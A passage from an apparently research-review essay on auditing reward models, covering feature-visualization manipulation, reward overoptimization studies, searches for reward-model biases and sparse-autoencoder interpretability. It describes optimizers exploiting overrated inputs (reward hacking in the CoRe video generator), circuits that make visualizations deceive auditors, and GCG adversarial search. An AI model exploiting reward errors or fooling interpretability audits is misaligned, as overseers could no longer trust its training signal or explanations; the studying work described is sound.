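3. An input that scores far above its true worth is therefore somewhere the optimizer may end up.

The different-path argument needs evidence that networks process the two kinds of input differently, and the exploit argument needs evidence that optimizers reach inputs the reward model overrates.

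### How a network processes optimized images

Geirhos and colleagues built a circuit that completely separates a unit's visualization from its ordinary behaviour. They started with an image classifier in which one unit responds to feathers, with activation $F$, and another to donuts, with activation $D$. They added a small detector whose output $E$ is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized image. A new unit then computes, in effect,

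$$A = \max(0,\, F - k(1-E)) + \max(0,\, D - kE)$$

where $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, the second term is 0 and the new unit responds exactly as the feather unit does. For an optimized image, the first term is 0, so feature visualization produces a donut. The detector's task is easy, because an optimized image looks unnatural from the starting noise to the final result, and it was right 99.49% of the time. When the researchers gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make a unit's visualization show any picture they liked, including the Mona Lisa.

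They also did this without a detector, by adding units that are inactive on photographs and respond only to the much stronger activations that optimization produces. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Someone who inspected the architecture could notice these additions. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided them by retraining an existing network, which changes how it responds far from real images but largely preserves its behaviour on real ones. An auditor who relied only on feature visualization could accept a fabricated explanation, although Bareeva and colleagues also describe a defence that recovers what a unit really responds to.

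Such manipulations support the different-path argument but don't refute the exploit argument. The altered feather unit does respond strongly to the donut picture. If that unit were the output of a reward model, the picture would wrongly explain how the model scores ordinary inputs, but it would also be a real exploit, provided an optimizer could produce it.

Deliberate tampering shows only what is possible, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered classifier. For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between two images' activations. They rescaled the results so that 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. For example, if two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.5, and a cat and an airplane have a correlation of 0.3, then a cat visualization with a correlation of 0.32 to the cat photographs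 gets a similarity of 0.1.

The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a visualization of a class had about as much in common with photographs of that class as with photographs of anything else. It rose in the last third, but some rise is unavoidable because the researchers had optimized each image to activate the same output unit as the photographs.

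The test covered one visualization method and mainly one network. It is still relevant because a reward, like the class scores, is a network's final output. A researcher could run the same test on a reward model by comparing an optimized transition with real transitions in which the agent reaches a coin and with ordinary unrewarded ones. Geirhos and colleagues warn that passing the test does not prove that a visualization is trustworthy.

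Generated inputs need this test too, because a picture can look realistic to a person and still produce unusual activations in the network. In the internal representations of the reward model that *CoRe* examined, only 1.3% of the nearest neighbours of real or generated videos came from the other group.

### What the highest-scoring input leaves open

Some of the trouble with high-scoring inputs has nothing to do with realism. Suppose a reward depends on two features, each between 0 and 1: $a$, how close the agent is to the coin, and $b$, how much of the wall at the end of the level is visible. Two reward models might be

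$$R_1 = 0.9a + 0.1b \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_2 = 0.1a + 0.9b$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ both give their highest reward, 1, when $a$ and $b$ are 1, and their lowest, 0, when $a$ and $b$ are 0. A perfect search for the best and worst inputs would therefore return the same two pictures for both models. But when the agent is at the coin and no wall is visible, $R_1$ gives 0.9 and $R_2$ gives 0.1.

Geirhos and colleagues prove limits on how well a function's value on a new input can be predicted from only its highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them. Guessing the halfway point between those values is wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, and even for much simpler classes such as functions that only ever increase, no way of using this information guarantees a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether the new input scores closer to the top or the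 bottom. Such guarantees are possible only under strong assumptions, for example that the function is a straight line in a single variable.

This is a worst-case result, and researchers usually know more about a network than its two extremes. But it applies equally to the highest-scoring frame in a set of recordings and to the best output of a GAN, so it doesn't support a realism constraint. It is a reason to look at middling scores and at pairs that differ in one respect. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always alongside other methods such as dataset examples, which they note can also be manipulated.

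### What people learn from real and synthetic images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people can predict a network's response. Participants looked at reference images that very strongly or very weakly activate one feature map, a set of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. They then chose which of two new photographs activates the feature map strongly. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

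| Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, 10 participants | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, repeated in the second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strong image, second experiment | 73% | About 65% |

Participants who saw no reference images did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the synthetic images helped. But in the first experiment, people made more than twice as many mistakes with synthetic images as with photographs, and took about 3.7 seconds longer to reach a correct answer. Experts did no better than lay people in the second experiment, which had 23 participants.

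Borowski and colleagues argue that, when the aim is to understand natural inputs, their results contradict the claim, often made by researchers who favour synthetic images, that these images show more precisely what a unit responds to because they aren't confined to the data manifold. They also consider the objection that real reference images have an unfair advantage because the test images are real too, and answer that explanations are mainly meant for natural inputs. That answer is reasonable for a network that classifies photographs, but for a reward model it assumes the point in dispute, because an optimizer may produce inputs unlike any that exist now.

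The test photographs also came from the extremes of each feature map's range, which made the task as easy as possible. The study did not include images from a GAN, so it does not show whether latent search would help people as much as photographs do. Görgün and colleagues succeeded with feature-matched images in a similar test, which hints that latent search might at least do better than plain optimization.

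### Optimizers do reach overrated inputs

The evidence for the exploit argument comes mostly from studies of overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so that they could measure true quality without paying for huge numbers of human judgements. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of text responses labelled by the gold model, then optimized responses for a small model's score and checked the result with the gold model.

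One of their optimizers was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. The gold score rose at first and later fell, following

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized and original distributions of responses, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, for example, the peak is 1.25 at a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 draws. The researchers chose the formula using data up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the score rose and fell in a similar way but followed a slightly different formula.

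Random errors alone would not explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing responses with higher scores would then still raise true quality on average, though only by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues expect that the fall comes mainly from responses outside the reward model's training distribution. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They did not test this interpretation of the curve by examining individual responses. An input outside the training distribution also need not be garbled, since a very long answer is still readable text.

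Training the learned reward model on more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling reached. The gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse.

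Their theory also implies that optimization beyond a divergence of about $\log M$ cannot be relied on to improve true quality further. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is about $\log n - 1$, so the number of candidates worth searching grows at most roughly in proportion to $M$, the number of comparisons. An optimizer with enough computing power can exceed that limit for any fixed dataset. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this with human preferences or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

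### A trained generator as a search

Latent search and training a generator on a reward are closely related:

$$\max_z \; R(G_\theta(z)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[R(G_\theta(z))\big]$$

Latent search keeps the generator's weights $\theta$ fixed, while training the generator on the reward changes them, which changes the set of inputs it can make. Both methods follow the same gradient of the reward with respect to the image. When two outputs are equally good, both favour the one that the reward model scores higher, so they accumulate errors in which the score is too high. A generator trained this way for long enough produces inputs that the reward model overrates.

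*CoRe* reports this process in a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. Its reward model scores the generator's noisy internal representation of a video rather than the finished video. The researchers trained the reward model on pairs of videos with one marked as preferred, froze it, and then trained the generator to raise the score. In one run, they also kept training the generator to imitate real videos, as an anchor. Dynamic degree is the percentage of test videos with substantial motion.

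| Generator updates | Reward | Dynamic degree | Image quality | Consistency of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

About 49 of the 72 test videos showed motion at the start of training, and about 20 did at the end. Consistency rose because a subject that never moves looks the same in every frame. The generated samples also became more alike inside the reward model. Their spread was slightly larger than that of real videos at the start, but only 74% as large after 1,000 updates.

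The paper's other results with a fixed reward model are less clear. In one run, dynamic degree had hardly changed after 500 updates, but image quality had fallen by about eight points. In another run with the anchor, the reward showed no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates. The evidence is therefore stronger for the general claim that a high reward can accompany worse videos than for any particular account of what gets worse. As the researchers suggest, this reward model may also be unusually easy to exploit because the generator can adjust its internal representation directly and in very small steps.

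Retraining the reward model did not solve the problem on its own. When the researchers kept updating it on the generator's latest output without the full method's constraints, dynamic degree rose above its starting value and then collapsed to between 17 and 19. Those constraints stop rewarding the generator once its sample scores as highly as a matching real video, and keep the features of the two videos close together.

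### An input that no policy can reach

CoinRun's program draws every frame, so no sequence of actions produces a screen full of static. A policy's return depends only on the transitions it makes, so the reward model could give static a reward of a million without changing which policy is best. The exploit argument fails for static because optimization can't lead a policy to it.

The static can still suggest hypotheses, as Filan's optimized frames did, but these then have to pass a test on realistic inputs.

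Whether an input is reachable also depends on the environment, not on the reward model. A robot rewarded through a camera might cover the lens or point the camera at a flickering screen. A video generator's output goes straight to the reward model, with no game program in between. When *CoRe* trained its generator without the anchor, the reward reached about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos began to blur after about 15 updates, had grid-like patterns by 24, and had collapsed by 100. If someone had found similar patterns beforehand by optimizing the input directly, dismissing them as unrealistic would have been a mistake.

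### An input that only long optimization reaches

A reward model error can be almost harmless under light optimization but serious under heavy optimization. Suppose one in a million responses from the original policy triggers a large error. For a given prompt, best-of-1,000 sampling has about a 0.1% chance of drawing such a response, at a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats from the original policy. With a million draws, the chance is about 63%, the divergence is about 12.8 nats, and the error largely determines which response is chosen.

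During reinforcement learning, a policy may reach a rare response without first producing it by chance. If slightly unusual responses score slightly higher, the policy can move towards the error step by step. A report of an unrealistic high-reward input is therefore much more useful if it includes how much optimization it took to reach the input and whether the reward rose steadily along the way. The amount of optimization matters because someone may later train on the same reward model for longer than its designers intended.

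A penalty for departing from the original policy can keep the policy from reaching the reward model's error, but it doesn't correct the error. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

Another option is to cap the reward. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (Weng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) transforms the reward so that it levels off near the score of real examples that have the desired attribute. If a coin scores 10 and the reward levels off there, an input that used to score 1,200 now scores no more than a coin. Making that input even stranger then adds little reward, but the optimizer may still produce it instead of a coin if the input is easier to produce.

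### A realistic input that the model misjudges

The nearly still videos are realistic inputs that get the wrong score, since plenty of real videos show hardly any motion. Weng and colleagues describe another way this can happen. A reward model for a visual attribute learns from examples with and without it, but those examples may also differ in their subjects, scenes or composition. If most of the oil paintings in the training data were landscapes and most of the photographs were portraits, the model might reward hills instead of brushstrokes. It would then score an ordinary photograph of hills too high. Weng and colleagues try to prevent this by adding counterexamples with similar content but without the attribute.

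The different-path argument is a reason to ignore such an input only if a test of the activations shows that the network processes it unusually. Under the exploit argument, the input also counts as a defect, because an optimizer can easily produce more hills.

Neither argument applies well to realistic inputs that score too low, such as Filan's edited frames of an agent jumping up to a coin, because both are about inputs with high scores.

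### The purpose decides

To explain how a reward model scores ordinary inputs, a researcher should weight each input by how often the model will receive similar ones. In CoinRun, static then gets almost no weight, so a realism constraint helps. This conclusion applies only to the kinds of play the generator learned from, for the same reasons that it is hard to choose a distribution in advance.

An optimizer can exploit a reward model's error on an input only if it can reach that input, whether or not the input looks realistic. A frame of the agent inside a sealed room may look normal even though no sequence of actions leads there. A grid of coloured squares looks nothing like a real video, but a video generator can produce it.

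A realism constraint can hide the exploits a researcher is looking for. Görgün and colleagues designed their method to discourage artificial features that activate a network strongly but lie far from real images. That makes sense for an explanation, but those features may be the ones an optimizer would exploit. Similarly, a generator trained on recorded play may be unable to draw a legal move that a later policy discovers if the move wasn't in the recordings.

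The strength of the constraint matters as well. Suppose a video generator makes a certain kind of flawed video once in a billion samples, and the reward model scores it 25 points higher than all other videos. Further training with the usual penalty ideally multiplies each video's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta R(x)}$, with a larger $\beta$ for a weaker penalty. The flawed videos then make up a share of

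$$\frac{10^{-9}\,e^{25\beta}}{1 - 10^{-9} + 10^{-9}\,e^{25\beta}}$$

About 99% of the sampled videos are flawed when $\beta$ is 1, but only about 0.03%, or one in 3,700, when $\beta$ is 0.5. A researcher who sampled with $\beta$ at 0.5 could look through hundreds of videos and find nothing wrong, while a generator trained with $\beta$ at 1 would produce almost nothing but flawed ones. The search should therefore favour high rewards at least as strongly as the planned training will. Changing $\beta$ will not reveal a flawed video that the researcher's generator cannot make.

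A completely unconstrained search tends to return the largest error and miss the others. In the *CoRe* experiments, training without the anchor led to blurred and garbled videos, while one run with the anchor led to clean but nearly motionless ones. Someone who had seen only the garbled videos would have had no reason to suspect that nearly motionless ones could also score highly. Searching at several constraint strengths, from strict to none, gives a better chance of finding both kinds of error.

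## Text reward models, with a language model as the generator

Searching at several constraint strengths is easier with text than with images, because a language model can both write realistic inputs and compute their probabilities.

A response is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it can't be changed by a small amount, as an image can by brightening a pixel by 0.02. A reward model's first layer turns each token into a vector, and the reward has a gradient with respect to that vector. But a small step along the gradient usually ends at a vector that doesn't match any token, so a search over real text has to swap whole tokens. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion possible two-token responses and 2 quadrillion three-token ones.

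A language model replaces the GAN as the source of plausible inputs. It computes the probability of each next token given the text so far, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response. Since most text reward models are built to train a language model, the obvious generator is the model about to be trained. The researcher still has to choose the prompts, which are part of the coverage distribution.

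### Trading realism against reward

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the language model gives response $x$ to a fixed prompt. We want a distribution $q$ whose responses score highly on average but which stays close to $p$. One way to write this is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R(x)] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the drift from $p$, and $b$ is the price of each nat (the unit of drift when logarithms are natural). Now define

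$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{R(x)/b}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $p(x)\,e^{R(x)/b}$ over all responses. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$b \ln Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $q$. The second is never positive, and it is 0 only when $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ is the best choice. This is the formula from the earlier sections, with $b = 1/\beta$.

Lowering $b$ from 2 to 1 can turn a rare kind of output into almost the only kind, as in the example of the flawed videos.

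Sampling exactly from $q^*$ is difficult because a language model writes one token at a time, and the correct weight for each token depends on the average of $e^{R/b}$ over every way of finishing the response.

### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest approximation is to keep the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, and its drift is easy to calculate. For any response, let $u$ be the share of the language model's responses that score lower. For a random response, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. All $n$ draws fall below a given $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the winner's $u$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. This is also the factor by which the selection multiplies the probability of that response. The drift is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners, and since $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for them,

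$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Ties between responses can only lower the drift, so the formula is an upper bound. For $n = 64$ it gives 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.17 nats. Doubling that drift takes about 1,550 draws.

If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 64 responses scores about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. With the same drift, $q^*$ averages about 2.5 standard deviations above it, using a $b$ of about 0.4 standard deviations. Best-of-64 therefore loses little, and it has two advantages in practice. It makes no response more than 64 times as likely as before, whereas $e^{R/b}$ has no such limit. It also uses only the ranking of the responses, so it works the same way for reward models with different scales. In the study by Christian and colleagues, score variance ranged from less than 0.001 for one model to 12 for another, so the same $b$ would barely change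 the generator's responses for the first model but could change them a lot for the second.

A researcher who wants to read 20 high-scoring responses can sample 64 responses to each of 20 prompts and keep the highest-scoring one for each prompt. This requires 1,280 samples, and the language model writes all of them without any steering.

### Scoring every one-token response

Christian and colleagues avoided sampling by limiting responses to a single token, so they could score every possible response. They tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. Nine were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For each model, they scored every token in its vocabulary, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama.

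The models' rankings differed substantially, even between models from the same developer. One model ranked "LOVE" highest and slurs and words for violence lowest. Another ranked "freedom" highest, and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that these words appear disproportionately in the rejected examples of harmlessness training, so the models learned to penalize the words themselves.

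Many tokens scored badly on both the prompt for the best thing ever and the prompt for the worst, and evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both, so the ranking for "worst" was not simply the reverse of the ranking for "best". More common words also tended to score higher. This effect was significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word is, it was significant in two, five and eight models respectively.

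To compare the models with people, they used data from a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The rank correlations imply that two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order on average, while a reward model and the users agreed on only about 65%. The users ranked "Universe" first, but the models ranked it 320th on average. "Black people" ranked about 200th with the users and about 6,600th with the models. Some disagreement is expected, because the users are not a representative sample and they saw pictures as well as words.

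Scoring the whole vocabulary covers every one-token response, but hardly any of these responses resemble what a chatbot would write. The researchers found that fine-tuned language models mostly gave the highest probabilities to words like "The" and "A". It is harmless for a reward model to give a code fragment a low score as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is, and a policy would rarely produce one anyway. The low scores for groups of people are more worrying, although the study doesn't show how they carry over to full sentences or to a policy trained on these models.

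For longer responses, the researchers used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method developed to find prompts that break a chatbot's safety training. It improves the text step by step, using the gradient to suggest token swaps. The model that scored "LOVE" at 4.6 scored it at 9.0 when it was between pairs of asterisks, which mark bold text. One of the longest results scored 9.7 and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" This is more readable than Filan's static, but both came from searches that did not favour likely text.

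A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), used the same exhaustive search and found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma. These differences matched differences between the original language models, and they persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models while controlling the source and amount of preference data. If the generator and the reward model come from the same language model, they may share biases, and the generator may rarely write the responses that would expose them. A second generator from another model family would be a useful check.

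### Rewriting real responses

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to edit existing responses. Each explanation starts from a prompt and two responses, one of which the reward model prefers. GPT-4o finds the words in a response that bear on one attribute, such as harmlessness or clarity, then rewrites the response, focusing on those words. It makes the preferred response worse on that attribute or the other one better. With 15 attributes, each comparison yields 30 rewrites. Those that reverse the reward model's preference are called counterfactuals, and the rest semifactuals.

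The researchers tested three fairly small reward models (0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters) on 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. The table lists how often each method found a counterfactual for both responses in a comparison. Polyjuice is an older program that perturbs text with a small language model.

| Dataset | Polyjuice | Random rewrites by GPT-4o | Rewrites by attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
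| Harmlessness | 26% | 22% | 69% |
| Helpfulness | 13% | 21% | 80% |
| HelpSteer2 (long responses) | – | 4% | 33% |

Much of the advantage comes from the instructions. The other methods had no instruction to improve the losing response, and random changes rarely make a response better. The rewrites by attribute also stayed closer in meaning to the originals.

Jiang and colleagues then counted how often changing each attribute reversed a preference. On the harmlessness data, the only one of the three models trained on that dataset was especially sensitive to rewrites that made the preferred response more harmful. This is good evidence that the method detects real differences between reward models. The method also revealed a fault in that model. Making the good response to a question about betting on dog fights disrespectful to the user raised its reward. The researchers saw similar behaviour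 in two reward models with 8 billion parameters.

The rate of reversals depends partly on the data, because a small edit can't close a large reward gap between two responses. The list of attributes also limits what the method can find. For example, the list doesn't include redundant spaces.

A rewrite can also change more than the intended attribute. GPT-4o might fix a typo or tidy the punctuation while making a response more polite, and the reward model's score may change because of those edits instead. An image generator has the same problem if it draws a wall whenever it draws a coin. To address this, Reber and colleagues (2024) rewrite the response a second time to restore the original attribute, then compare the two rewrites. The language model produced both, so its incidental changes should largely cancel out.

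### Letting a language model propose the biases

More recent methods find biases without a fixed list. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose biases in plain words and refine them over several rounds. The method recovered known biases and found new ones. It showed that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favoured responses with redundant spacing or invented facts. The paper also reports evidence that evolutionary refinement works better than picking the best proposals from a single large batch. A related method, *BiasScope* (2026), looks for unknown biases in language models that act as judges, which is a different task from explaining a numerical reward.

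*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scores one response higher than another. Given the two responses, the language model proposes behaviours that may account for the difference. To pass testing, adding a proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower its reward. The language model learns first from examples by GPT-4o, then from comparisons between proposals that passed both tests and proposals that didn't.

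The table covers one of the study's three reward models and shows the share of proposals that passed. The explainer in the last two rows has 4 billion parameters.

| Source of the proposals | Adding | Removing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| Explainer, after GPT-4o's examples | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| Explainer, after feedback from the reward model | 65% | 59% | 48% |

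The last explainer passes both tests more often than the roughly 38% expected if the tests were independent, so proposals that pass one test tend to pass the other, as one would expect if many of them describe something real. The other two reward models gave similar results, with smaller gains. Part of the improvement is unsurprising, because the explainer was trained to pass the kind of test used to measure it.

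Even so, about half of the explanations failed at least one test. GPT-4o's proposals sounded plausible enough to serve as training examples, but nearly two thirds failed. These failure rates are a good reason to test a language model's explanation of why one response scored higher than another before relying on it.

It is also still worth checking reward models for known biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found that they still had problems with length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three. The models also favoured the styles of particular language models and were sensitive to the order of answers.

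### Finding good responses that score too low

Best-of-$n$ sampling finds responses that the reward model may overrate. Taking the lowest-scoring ones instead mostly returns responses that really are bad. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, get around this by changing the generator. To find good responses with low scores, they start with a language model trained to write good responses and steer it towards low reward. At each step, the model lists its $k$ most likely next tokens, and the method picks the token $t$ that maximizes

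$$-R(\text{text so far} + t) + \alpha \ln \pi(t)$$

where $\pi(t)$ is the language model's probability for the token. The weight $\alpha$ has a similar role to $b$. (The printed formula has the opposite sign on the second term, which would favour unlikely tokens and is probably a slip.) For bad responses with high scores, they train a second language model on the same preferences with the labels reversed, and steer it towards high reward.

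The reward model was trained on complete responses, but here it has to score unfinished ones. Pathmanathan and Huang cite earlier evidence that this works well enough in practice.

The experiments used reward models with 7 billion parameters and two safety datasets. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged whether each generated response was still good or bad as intended. For good responses, the method found more scoring errors than random changes or Jiang and colleagues' attribute prompts did. For bad responses, the simpler methods did about as well. Low scores for good responses seem to depend more on the particular reward model than high scores for bad responses do, so a search that doesn't use that model's scores tends to miss them.

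The researchers then added the misjudged responses to the training data with corrected preferences. On average, this made the reward models more robust to padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings, while accuracy on ordinary test pairs stayed about the same. The corrections depend on the assumption that a model trained to write good responses still does so when steered towards low reward. Filan's adversarial training depended on a similar assumption about its labels, though here two outside models checked a sample.

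### Looking inside still takes texts

Sparse autoencoders, which *SAFER* uses to split a network's activations into features, offer a different approach. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the reward directly from these features:

$$R = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its learned weight. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, there are 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active for any response. One can see which features raised a score and change a weight to alter the reward model's preferences.

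This method still requires choosing inputs, because it uses three sets of texts. The autoencoder learned its features from 50 million sequences of web text, and the weights came from a preference dataset. To name each feature, the researchers searched another preference dataset for passages that activated it, and GPT-4o described what the passages had in common. A feature that rarely activates on that dataset gets no name. A name can also hide an important difference. For example, the passages for a feature labelled "Profanity" include one about a robot that swears a lot and one about a person who has decided to stop swearing, and a reward model that penalizes this feature would penalize both.

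The dataset can have a large effect on how features are described. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues fine-tuned small language models with reinforcement learning, then applied sparse autoencoders to them, using film reviews as the inputs. GPT-4's descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films for 21 of the 50 selected features in a model trained to write positive text, and for 13 of 50 in the original model before that training. The researchers think it highly unlikely that so many features were really about films. If every input is a film review, a feature for negative opinions looks the same as a feature for negative opinions of films.

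Other projects deliberately narrow the choice of features. *SAFER* looks for features on a safety dataset and keeps those rated most relevant to safety. *SparseRM* (2025) selects features that separate preferred from rejected responses and takes their descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public collection. On a dataset about truthfulness, four of its top ten features were directly about whether a statement is correct. Neither method will find a feature that the chosen dataset doesn't activate.

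The *reward-lens* library can measure how well each feature lines up with the reward direction by taking a product of two vectors, without running any text through the model. The features must first be learned from texts, though. The library's developer had proposed this analysis for whole reward models but had not yet carried it out.

The library's main experiment shows why these measurements need testing on actual responses. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the final activations, one can calculate exactly how much each layer's components add to it. In one 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the last layer's feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in 199 of 200 pairs of responses on helpfulness. A second method, activation patching, copies a component's activations from one response into the other and records how the reward changes. For one helpfulness pair, patching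 the last block had almost no effect, although that block contributed 5.6 points to the difference in reward, while patching the first block changed the reward by 30.3 points.

Across all 64 components, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 for this model and −0.03 for a second one. Each average comes from only three pairs, so the exact values mean little. The measures probably disagree partly because other parts of the network can compensate for a change in a late layer, while a change in an early layer affects everything after it.

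Patching activations from one response into another may put the network in a state that no text would produce. The library includes a check that measures how far a patched state is from ordinary ones and flags unusual states that have a large effect on the reward.

The choice of pairs also matters for the library's bias tests. Its built-in test for confident wording uses only two pairs, on which one reward model penalized confidence and the other rewarded it. The documentation recommends that users supply their own examples. Patching every component for one pair takes about 30 minutes on a data-centre graphics card, so patching all 695 pairs in the study would take about two weeks per model.
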